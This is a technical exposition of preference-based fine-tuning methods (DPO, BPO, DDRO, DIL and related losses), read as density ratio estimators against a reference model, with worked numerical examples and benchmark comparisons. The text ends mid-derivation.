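# Fine-tuned language models as density ratio estimators against their reference model

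## What is the ratio between a fine-tuned model and its reference?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word), and it generates a response by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it for a purpose such as summarizing forum posts or answering questions helpfully. In many fine-tuning methods, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. Dividing a response's probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the frozen copy shows how much more or less likely fine-tuning has made that response.

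Statisticians call this quotient a density ratio, meaning the probability of an item under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Although the word "density" refers to continuous quantities, the definition also applies to discrete ones such as text. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* (Hines and Miles, 2025) lists uses of density ratios, which include correcting for biased samples, spotting outliers and finding change points in time series. Many papers study how to estimate density ratios from samples and how those estimates go wrong.

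In fine-tuning, the logarithm of the ratio also serves as a score for how good a response is, and the average of that logarithm is the usual penalty for moving too far from the reference model. How far to trust the score depends on how well this ratio approximates another ratio that nobody can observe directly.

### From token probabilities to a ratio

The probability of a whole response is a product. Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T. Then, as Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write it,

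p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explicitly includes the probability of an end-of-text marker in the product of token probabilities. Without the marker, the product would be the probability that a text begins with y, whether or not it continues. A response whose tokens, including the end marker, have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. For 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Because products get this small, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

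The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. The fixed model it is compared with is called the reference model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reference model is usually the result of supervised fine-tuning, a round of training on good example answers. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at the first step of training the two assign the same probability to every response.

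With the prompt held fixed, let p(y) be the fine-tuned model's probability for a response y, and q(y) the reference model's. The model ratio is p(y)/q(y), and the log-ratio is its natural logarithm. The log-ratio is zero if training left the response's probability unchanged and positive if training made the response more likely. Because both probabilities are products over tokens, the ratio is too, and small changes compound. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 52 times more likely.

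The average log-ratio, taken over responses drawn from the policy, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y)/q(y) ), summed over all responses y

KL(p ‖ q) is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A single log-ratio can be negative, but the average over responses drawn from the fine-tuned model never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. KL(q ‖ p) averages over responses drawn from the reference model and generally gives a different number.

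The density ratio p(y)/q(y) averages exactly 1 over draws from q, because the probabilities in the numerator sum to 1. The ratio also acts as an importance weight. We can estimate the average of a quantity under p using only samples from q, by multiplying each sample's value by its ratio and averaging the results. As Hines and Miles state, this requires q to give positive probability to everything that p can produce.

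### The penalized objective and its solution

The ratio describes what training did, and the developers' training objective provides a target for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model r(y) to those comparisons, then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Reward alone makes a poor objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on a few if they tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, a recipe that Korbak and colleagues trace back to work from 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning":

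maximize E[ r(y) ] − beta × KL(p ‖ q)

Here E is the average over responses drawn from the policy, and beta is a positive number that sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy, it can go inside the same average as the reward:

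maximize E[ r(y) − beta × log( p(y)/q(y) ) ]

Dividing by −beta turns the maximum into a minimum, and r(y)/beta is the same thing as log exp(r(y)/beta), so everything fits into one logarithm:

minimize E[ log( p(y) / ( q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) ) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta). The expression is not yet a distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses Z, and divide by it:

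p⋆(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The quantity to minimize is now KL(p ‖ p⋆) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when p equals p⋆. The optimal policy is therefore p⋆, which is the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories instead of single responses.

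Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/beta) is the evidence, and p⋆ is the posterior. On this reading the penalty belongs to the definition of the target and is no mere brake on training. For the present subject the more useful step is to divide both sides by q(y):

p⋆(y)/q(y) = exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

That is the target ratio for this objective. It depends on reward and beta only through reward divided by beta, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.

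### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives A most of its probability and produces D once in a thousand draws, yet D has by far the highest reward. Beta is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Target ratio | Log of target ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.235 | 0.39 | −0.94 |
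| B | 0.300 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.320 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.099 | 2 | 0.732 | 0.287 | 2.90 | 1.06 |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | 0.403 | 0.158 | 158 | 5.06 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z ≈ 2.55 | 1 | | |

The optimal policy produces D about one time in six. Its expected reward is 1.84 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.91 nats, so the objective is about 0.94, which is also log Z. The reference model would score 0.50, with no penalty. A policy that always answered D would get the full reward of 6 but incur a penalty of 6.91, the logarithm of 1,000, for a total of −0.91, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged.

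The result depends heavily on beta. The optimal policy gives D a probability of about 0.015 at beta 2 and about 0.95 at beta 0.5.

Averaged over draws from the reference model, the four ratios in the table come to 1, as they must. D contributes 0.158 of that average, even though it accounts for only one draw in a thousand. An average over a few hundred reference samples would most likely include no D and come to about 0.84.

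### Reading the reward back out of the policy

The formula for the optimum also runs backwards. Take logarithms, multiply by beta and rearrange:

r(y) = beta × log( p⋆(y)/q(y) ) + beta × log Z

For D this gives 5.06 + 0.94 = 6, its original reward. Beta times the log-ratio therefore equals each response's reward up to a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call beta times the log-ratio the implicit reward and define it for any policy, optimal or not.

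The shared constant would be a nuisance if anyone had to compute it. Z is a sum over every possible response, and for real text that sum is out of reach. Preference data make it unnecessary. The standard account of such data is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

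P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

In the example, annotators who follow this model choose C over B about 73% of the time and D over C about 98% of the time. When the implicit reward replaces r, the two beta × log Z terms cancel, so annotators' choices can be predicted from beta and the two language models' probabilities alone.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy to make that prediction fit. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

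loss = −log σ( beta × log( p(w)/q(w) ) − beta × log( p(l)/q(l) ) )

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update pushes the log-ratio of w up relative to that of l. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the probability of w can itself fall during training, as long as that of l falls by a larger factor. The size of the push depends on how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair, so it fades once the preferred response is well ahead.

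If 73% of a large set of labels on the pair C and B favour C, the average loss is lowest when C's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, since σ(1) is about 0.73. The true rewards also differ by 1, as do the logs of the target ratios in the table. The labels therefore determine the difference between the log-ratios without a separate reward model or a value for Z.

The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from his course on RLHF, shows that it needs four log-probabilities per pair, three subtractions, and a logistic function. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which by Lambert's estimate cuts peak memory by about half. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared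 with 57% for the best setting of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the task. Developers still use DPO, and Lambert gives Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, as examples, though he thinks of it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, because every reward function then has a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. But the equation that links reward and log-ratio holds at the optimum, and DPO applies it to a policy that is still being trained. Kim and colleagues observe that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization often keep training from reaching the optimum. Until it does, the implicit reward is the reward for which the current policy would be optimal,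 which can differ from the one behind the annotators' choices.

The log-ratio also doesn't require DPO training. It can be computed for any two models that assign probabilities to the same text, though this does not guarantee that it is useful as a reward. For example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the same formula to Llama and Gemma, two unrelated model families, and treats the difference between their log-probabilities as a relative implicit reward.

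### How a classifier yields a ratio

Statisticians usually have a harder problem than a developer with two language models, because they have samples from two distributions but can't evaluate either one. Hines and Miles warn that estimating each distribution separately and then dividing is unstable, because a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio. In the example, estimating the reference probability of D as 0.002 instead of 0.001 would cut the ratio from 158 to 79.

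The common alternative is to train a classifier. Suppose someone could draw responses from the optimal policy p⋆. They mix these with an equal number from the reference model q, label each response by its origin, and train a classifier to output c(y), the probability that y came from p⋆. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the contribution of a given response y to the average loss is proportional to

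−p⋆(y) × log c(y) − q(y) × log( 1 − c(y) )

Setting the derivative with respect to c(y) to zero gives

c(y) / ( 1 − c(y) ) = p⋆(y)/q(y)

The left side is the classifier's odds, and the right side is the density ratio. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, since with equal numbers of samples from both sources, the probability that y came from p⋆ is p⋆(y) / ( p⋆(y) + q(y) ). For the four responses, the ideal classifier outputs about 0.28, 0.52, 0.74 and 0.994, and converting these probabilities to odds gives the ratios in the table. When the output is near 1, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio. For example, if a classifier outputs 0.990 for D instead of 0.994, the estimated ratio drops to 99.

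If a classifier is trained on ten times as many reference samples as policy samples, its odds will be ten times too small, and the analyst has to multiply them by ten to recover the ratio. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes this correction for unbalanced classes, and also rescales the learned ratio so that its mean under the reference distribution is 1.

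In most implementations, the classifier is a neural network that outputs the log-ratio. Exponentiating this output keeps the estimated ratio positive. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) describes this set-up and adds that, if the model can represent the true ratio, minimizing the logistic loss recovers it exactly, including its scale. Some other classification losses recover the ratio only up to an unknown factor.

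The network's output can also have a built-in structure. *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) fits a statistical model by putting its log-density inside a classifier and training the classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. A policy paired with a frozen reference model has much the same form, because the log-ratio is the policy's adjustable log-probability minus the reference's fixed one. DPO passes differences of such log-ratios through a logistic function, so *BSO* (2026) places it among the ratio estimators based on logistic regression, within a wider family of losses known as Bregman divergences.

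### What is exact and what is estimated

One of the ratios involved, the model ratio, can be computed exactly up to rounding, so the word "estimation" can mislead here. For any given response, a program runs the policy and the reference model over the text once each, adds up each model's token log-probabilities, and subtracts the reference total from the policy total. The result is the log of the model ratio for that response, and more data would not change it.

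The KL divergence between the two models is an average of their log-ratios over all possible responses. Each log-ratio can be computed exactly, but the number of possible responses is unlimited, so in practice developers estimate the divergence from a sample. Amini and colleagues note that the plain sample average is right on average but noisy, and can even come out negative.

The target ratio, exp(r(y)/beta)/Z, can't be computed in real training because nobody knows the reward behind the annotators' choices, let alone Z. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction for pairs of responses. They compute the model ratio by running the two networks. The data ratio is the odds that annotators would prefer one response to the other, and nobody can compute it for a given pair because training has only a sample of labels.

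If training ends with a policy that gives response D a probability of 0.05, the model ratio is 0.05/0.001, which is exactly 50, and the implicit reward is 3.91. The target ratio is 158, with a logarithm of 5.06, so the exact ratio between the two models underestimates the target by a factor of about three. A developer couldn't detect this error from the two models' probabilities alone and would need outside information about how good D is, such as further labels on comparisons that include it.

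## Which density ratio does each training method estimate?

DPO pushes the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities towards a target set by annotators' choices. Several other methods use the same two models and similar data but push the ratio towards different targets. One target is how much more often a response appears among the answers people liked than among the reference model's own answers. The target depends on the loss and on the source of the training responses. Given the same labels, the target probabilities for a response under two of these methods can differ by a factor of about 80.

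### A family of losses for estimating ratios

Training a classifier with the logistic loss is one way to estimate a ratio from samples. Statisticians have others, and many of them follow one formula. Let R⋆ be the true ratio for some item, R the estimate, and h any strictly convex function with derivative h′. The Bregman divergence between the two is

h(R⋆) − h(R) − h′(R) × (R⋆ − R)

This is the vertical gap, at R⋆, between the curve h and its tangent line at R. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangent line except where they touch, so the gap is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. Averaging the gap over the distribution in the ratio's denominator gives the total error.

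The formula contains the unknown R⋆, but training can do without it. The term h(R⋆) does not depend on the estimate, so it can go. In what remains, R⋆ multiplies h′(R), and averaging that product over the denominator's distribution is the same as averaging h′(R) alone over the numerator's. The loss becomes

(average of h′(R) × R − h(R) over denominator samples) − (average of h′(R) over numerator samples)

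An analyst therefore needs only samples from the two distributions. Kim and colleagues explain that three standard estimators differ only in the choice of h: logistic regression, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). The table omits constants.

| Estimator | h(R) | Loss on a denominator sample | Loss on a numerator sample |
|---|---|---|---|
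| Logistic regression | R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R) | log(1 + R) | log(1 + 1/R) |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | R | −log R |
| LSIF | (R − 1)²/2 | R²/2 | −R |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, LSIF, KLIEP and logistic regression all give the same estimate, but they differ in which errors they penalize most. In the earlier example with four responses, the target ratio was 0.39 for the common response A and 158 for the rare response D. If the estimate for D is a third of its target, that adds 5.6 to the LSIF error, 0.07 to the KLIEP error and 0.0009 to the logistic error. The same mistake on A adds 0.02, 0.10 and 0.08, respectively. A model that can't fit both responses will therefore tend to fit D under LSIF and A under logistic regression.

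### Matching the odds of a preference

Kim and colleagues apply this family to preference pairs and call the result Bregman preference optimization, or BPO. They begin with DPO's optimal policy, p⋆. Dividing its probability for a preferred response w by that for a rejected response l cancels Z. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(w) − r(l)) is the odds that annotators prefer w, so the rewards drop out as well:

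p⋆(w)/p⋆(l) = q(w)/q(l) × ( P(w preferred to l) / P(l preferred to w) )^(1/beta)

The optimal policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/beta. In the example, annotators choose D over C 98% of the time, or odds of about 55 to 1. The reference model favours C by 99 to 1, so at beta 1 the optimal policy still produces C almost twice as often as D. Smaller values of beta amplify the annotators' preference. At beta 0.1, which Kim and colleagues use for dialogue, a 73% preference multiplies the reference odds by about 22,000.

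If someone knew these odds for every pair of responses, the whole policy would follow, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

The next step puts everything the data determine on one side of the equation and everything the language models determine on the other:

data: P(l preferred to w) / P(w preferred to l)

models: R = [ p(l) × q(w) / ( p(w) × q(l) ) ]^beta

Before training, R is 1 for every pair. Training should lower it to 0.37 for C preferred to B. The ratio on the data side compares the probabilities of two verdicts on the same pair, whereas an ordinary density ratio compares the probabilities of one item under two distributions.

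Kim and colleagues then place both sides in the Bregman formula. The data side is unknown for any single pair, but multiplying by it turns an average over pairs as annotators labelled them into an average over pairs with the labels reversed. Reversing a pair also turns R into 1/R. The loss that results needs only labelled pairs:

loss = average of h′(R) × R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Half the logistic h from the table gives the DPO loss, log(1 + R). KLIEP gives R + log R, and twice the LSIF function gives R² − 2/R. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO's optimal policy minimizes the loss from every valid h, provided the model can represent that policy and the data cover every pair.

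The choice of h also changes only the size of each pair's update, not its direction. In DPO, that size starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.09 once the implicit rewards put the odds at 10 to 1 in favor of the preferred response. Kim and colleagues propose another family, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), in which the size starts at the same value and a setting λ controls how it changes as the odds shift. At λ = 1.2, their best setting, the size at 10-to-1 odds is about 4, so a pair that the model already orders correctly gets a larger update than an undecided one. A reversed label on the same pair would produce an opposite update ten times as large, which keeps the minimum in the right place. When a dataset has only one label for a pair, that pair's own data provides no opposing update. Kim and colleagues stop R from falling below a floor, 0.01 in the dialogue runs, to keep training stable.

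### Win rate and diversity

Kim and colleagues compared losses by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, using the same reference model, beta and learning rate for each loss. GPT-4 judged the answers against the dataset's preferred ones, and predictive entropy measured how varied the answers were. The model trained with DPO won 48.5% of comparisons, with an entropy of 2.80. The win rate was 48.5% with KLIEP (entropy 2.90), 50.5% with LSIF (2.91) and 57.0% with SBA (3.01).

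f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with another divergence, which changes the target policy. In tests, one version raised the win rate to 53.5% but cut entropy to 2.37, while another raised entropy to 3.35 but had a win rate of only 34.5%. SBA improved on DPO on both measures, which suggests that changing the loss while keeping the target can avoid this trade-off.

The evidence for a large gain is weak, though. These tests used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of up to five percentage points, and SBA's 57.0% is the best result from eight settings of λ, the worst of which gave 46.0%. The gap was wider on summaries of Reddit posts, where SBA's win rate was 61.0% and DPO's was 47.0%, again on 100 prompts.

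On AlpacaEval 2, a larger test with 805 prompts, the new loss raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate to 19.1%, from 15.1% with DPO. Kim and colleagues report their highest score, 55.9%, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with a combination of their loss and SimPO. That score supports the choice of loss, but it isn't evidence about ratios between a policy and its reference, because SimPO has no reference model.

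The 2026 paper *BSO* extends the same derivation to safety. It subtracts a constant C from the reward of every unsafe response, which multiplies the target odds by exp(−C/beta) when w is unsafe and l is safe. With the logistic h, the loss is the same as that of SafeDPO, an earlier method that did not derive its safety margin this way. In tests on models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, scoring models rated *BSO*'s answers more helpful and less harmful than SafeDPO's. A large C makes training unstable, so the recipe swaps the labels when only the preferred response is unsafe and drops pairs where both are unsafe. Strictly speaking, training on the edited labels no longer estimates the ratio in the derivation, because the swapped labels are not annotators' judgments of helpfulness.

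### Preferred responses as a distribution to imitate

BPO learns from verdicts on pairs. Another group of methods treats the liked responses as samples from a distribution and tries to reproduce it. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, start from single verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down on one response. In their set-up, the reference model writes every response, and annotators then sort them into preferred and non-preferred. The rejected responses are thus the reference model's own. Write p₊ for the distribution of preferred responses, p₋ for that of the others, and t for the share that annotators prefer. Higuchi and Suzuki assume that t is the same for every prompt, so that the reference model is a fixed mixture:

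q = t × p₊ + (1 − t) × p₋

They want the policy to equal p₊. Dividing the mixture by p₊ gives

q/p₊ = t + (1 − t) × p₋/p₊

so the ratio of non-preferred to preferred responses determines how far the desired policy should depart from the reference. Their method, DDRO, puts the policy p in place of p₊ and solves for the ratio, which gives g = (q/p − t)/(1 − t). It then fits g to the two groups of samples with a Bregman loss, the logistic one in their experiments.

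The mixture also limits the target ratio. By Bayes' rule, p₊/q is the probability that annotators like a response, divided by t, so it can never exceed 1/t. If annotators like half of all responses, no response should become more than twice as likely as before. For a 200-token response, a doubling spread evenly across the tokens makes each one only about 0.35% more likely. The loss on a non-preferred response is undefined once the model ratio reaches 1/t.

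Real data are unlikely to satisfy the assumption. People will like more of the answers to an easy question than to a hard one, so t varies between questions. Higuchi and Suzuki also trained four different models on the same datasets, and the four reference models can't all equal the same mixture.

Their benchmark results are mixed. They compared DDRO with KTO and BCO, two other methods for unpaired verdicts. DDRO scored highest on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, for all four models. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, KTO led DDRO by 14 to 15 percentage points for every model, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe the gap as slight. They also trained DDRO on a paired dataset with the pairing discarded and compared it with DPO. DDRO beat DPO by 4 to 8 points on AlpacaEval, while DPO was narrowly ahead for three of the four models on both grade-school mathematics and general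 knowledge. Discarding the pairing did not visibly hurt DDRO here, which weakens Kim and colleagues' objection that unpaired labels can't record how people would choose between two particular responses.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, also want the policy to imitate the chosen responses, but they put the reference model in the denominator. The target ratio for their method, direct imitation learning or DIL, is p_chosen/q. Here Z equals exactly 1, because p_chosen is already a distribution, and the method needs no Bradley–Terry assumption and no beta. With LSIF, their default, the loss on one pair is

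−p(w)/q(w) + ½ × ( p(l)/q(l) )²

The second term requires responses sampled from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues use the dataset's rejected responses instead, because they want to make those responses less likely, and they report that the substitution works well in practice. However, it changes which density ratio the loss estimates, pulling the model ratio towards p_chosen/p_rejected.

The four-response example shows how much these targets differ. Suppose the reference model generates both responses in every pair, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and labels are unlimited. DDRO's mixture assumption then holds exactly, with t = 1/2.

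| Response | Reference probability | DPO's target ratio at beta 1 | Chosen over reference | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.300 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| C | 0.099 | 2.90 | 1.59 | 3.93 |
| D | 0.001 | 158 | 1.99 | 172 |

D wins nearly every comparison it appears in, but it appears in only about one in 500. It makes up 0.2% of the chosen responses, so a policy that imitates them perfectly would produce D 0.2% of the time. DPO's optimal policy would produce it 15.8% of the time, because D's wins over common responses imply a very high reward. When rejected responses are used in place of reference samples, the policy that minimizes the DIL loss produces D about 14% of the time. In this example, the substitution moves DIL most of the way from imitation to DPO.

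Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, treat KTO and BCO as estimators of the divergence between the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by a function of the preferred-to-rejected density ratio, and the function depends on the loss. For a logistic loss such as BCO's, the weight is the ratio to the power 1/beta, up to normalization. KTO, in the simplified form they analyse, is a poor ratio estimator because its loss pushes the implicit reward up without limit if a response is more common among the preferred ones and down without limit if it is less common. The optimal reward therefore depends only on whether the ratio is above or below 1. They also extend the approach from pairs to ranked lists, with higher-ranked responses in the numerator and lower-ranked ones in the denominator.

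| Method | Ratio that training matches | Where the rejected responses come from |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and BPO | Odds of the opposite verdict on a pair | The losing side of a labelled pair, whoever wrote it |
| DDRO | Non-preferred over preferred | The reference model, with annotators' labels |
| DIL, as derived | Chosen over reference | None needed; the reference model supplies the denominator |
| DIL, as trained | Chosen over rejected | The preference dataset |
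| BCO | Preferred over rejected | The preference dataset |

### Does a reward define a density ratio?

Density ratio estimation usually starts with samples from two populations, but reward-based training has samples from only one. The numerator is the target distribution, the reference model reweighted by exp(r(y)/beta). We have a formula for this distribution but no samples from it. The reward could come from a program that checks answers, with no human data. A sceptic can therefore say that RLHF fits a policy to a reward, and that calling the result a density ratio estimate adds little more than a name.

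Xiao and colleagues reply that RLHF is a form of imitation learning. They write the policy as q(y) × exp(r(y))/Z, where q is the reference model, and find the reward r that makes the chosen responses most probable. Z is the average of exp(r(y)) over everything the reference model might write, which they approximate with an average over just two responses, the chosen one and the rejected one. The loss then becomes exactly the Bradley–Terry loss that developers use to train reward models.

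The algebra is right, but the approximation is too crude to show that the two goals are the same. It uses only two responses in place of an average over all possible responses, and one of the two is the response whose probability is being maximized. In the four-response example, exact imitation gives D a probability of 0.002, while a perfect Bradley–Terry reward followed by reinforcement learning at beta 1 gives it 0.158. Xiao and colleagues derive DPO in a similar way, from a contrastive loss that recovers p_chosen/q up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. Their derivation assumes the rejected response is an independent draw from the reference model. In preference data, the rejected response is the one that lost to the chosen response, so bad responses are more common among rejected responses than among independent draws.

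The identity from Kim and colleagues is a better defence of the ratio reading, because it needs no samples from the target policy. Any two distributions with positive probabilities have a ratio, and annotators' judgments are samples that give information about it. The ratio reading also led to losses other than DPO's that have the same optimal policy, which the reward derivation alone had not produced.

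### What pairs leave open

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so very different policies can fit the same labels. Suppose the data compare only B with C, and the labels fix the odds of C to B at 0.9. A policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.600, 0.210, 0.189 and 0.001 fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that gives them 0.600, 0.100, 0.090 and 0.210. The second policy makes C less likely than it was under the reference model, even though annotators preferred C, and makes D 210 times more likely, although the data include no comparisons with D.

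Kim and colleagues' proof that pairwise odds identify the policy assumes data on every pair. A real dataset often has only one pair per prompt, out of a vast number of possible responses. The odds for all other pairs depend on how the network generalizes from the pairs it was trained on.

DDRO and DIL have separate loss terms for liked and disliked responses, so they constrain each log-ratio, not only the difference between them. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, the probability of chosen responses kept falling under DPO and SimPO and fell least under DIL. They connect this to results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B scored 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after DIL. On Mistral-7B the scores were 28.1%, 21.8% and 32.2%, but KTO scored higher than DIL, at 36.6%. Keeping the chosen responses likely may help with mathematics,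 but the DIL target is evidently not the only way to get that benefit.

Xiao and colleagues also report a 65.0% win rate for DIL against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Kim and colleagues report 48.5% for DPO with the same base model, dataset and type of judge. This 11-point difference between the DPO baselines is larger than the gain over DPO that either group reports on this dataset, so DIL's win rate can't be compared with the one Kim and colleagues report for BPO.

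### When the policy cannot reach the target

Proofs that DPO finds the right policy usually assume that the policy can take any set of probabilities. A neural network can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing one response's probability changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, of the implicit rewards the network can represent, DPO finds the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call this a projection, and they call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set it can reach. The weights can determine which reward DPO finds, but only when the network can't represent the true reward.

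Their example has three responses, F, G and H, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can make F more likely only by making G less likely. When nearly all the comparisons are between F and H, DPO raises θ to match the annotators, who prefer F to H 73% of the time. At beta 1, F's probability rises to 0.67 and G's drops to 0.09, although G is the best response, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. When nearly all the comparisons are between F and G, DPO lowers θ, G's probability rises to 0.51, and the average reward rises to 1.20.

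The two cases differ only in which pairs are compared. In both, the labels are unlimited and error-free, and the reference model covers every response. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this failure because it can always leave the policy unchanged, so the average reward never has to fall. Changing the Bregman loss would not help, because when the data compare only F and H, the policy can match those labels exactly, and every choice of h leads to the same bad value of θ.

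It is less clear how much this matters for large models. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues is an approximation for large beta, where the policy stays close to the reference, and a model with one parameter is extremely restricted. They also point out that a training set usually has far fewer pairs than a model has parameters. A large model might therefore fit every training pair, and the conflict would then appear in responses outside the data.

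Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds two adjustable numbers to the loss for each pair. These can absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing anything that would change which policy RLHF chooses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. A gain of that size fits their diagnosis, but the extra numbers could also help by absorbing label noise.

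### Consistency without a preference model

Higuchi and Suzuki see a different misspecification in DPO, in its model of the annotators. Suppose people prefer F to G, G to H and H to F, each 70% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, however much data there is. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair. DDRO does not model how people choose, and Higuchi and Suzuki prove that it is consistent, meaning that with enough data the policy converges to p₊ whatever pattern the preferences follow.

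The cycle shows that the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong, but not that DDRO learns a better policy. If the reference model generates the three responses equally often, each wins half of its comparisons, so p₊ equals the reference distribution. DPO assigns the three responses equal rewards, which also leaves the policy unchanged from the reference. The two methods would produce different policies only if the sampling were unequal or the preference pattern were less symmetrical.

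The guarantee assumes the fixed mixture. Its error bound includes a term for how closely the policy class can approach p₊, and more data does not reduce this term. The bound also contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that p₊ gives to any response it can produce. If the least likely response has 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each, 1/m² is around 10¹²⁰. The theorem therefore describes what happens with unlimited data and gives no useful bound for a dataset of realistic size.

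It also does not cover the loss that Higuchi and Suzuki used in their experiments. To suppress spikes in the gradient, they passed each term through a log-sigmoid function, which moves the minimum. If the true ratio of non-preferred to preferred responses is g, the altered loss on its own is minimised at an estimate of (2g − 1)/(2 − g) when g is between one half and 2. A true ratio of 0.6 is therefore estimated as 0.14, and any true ratio at or below one half is estimated as zero.

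## How does the error grow as the two models move apart?

Even a training method with the right target makes errors when data are limited, and the errors grow as the fine-tuned model moves away from its reference. Limited data create two problems that are easy to confuse. In the averaging problem, the developer knows the ratio exactly but gets a noisy result when using it to reweight a limited number of reference samples. In the learning problem, the ratio is unknown and a model has to estimate it from samples. A developer who has both language models faces only the averaging problem for the model ratio, but faces both problems for the target ratio.

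### Averaging with a known ratio

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity f(y), such as a politeness score, over responses from the fine-tuned model p, but has only n responses from the reference model q. Write R(y) for p(y)/q(y). The importance-weighted estimate is

estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(yᵢ) × R(yᵢ)

It is right on average. The n terms are independent, so the variance of their mean is the variance of one term divided by n:

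variance = ( E_q[ f² × R² ] − E_p[ f ]² ) / n

Here E_q is an average over draws from q, and E_p an average over draws from p. The simplest test sets f to 1 for every response. The true answer is then 1, and the variance becomes

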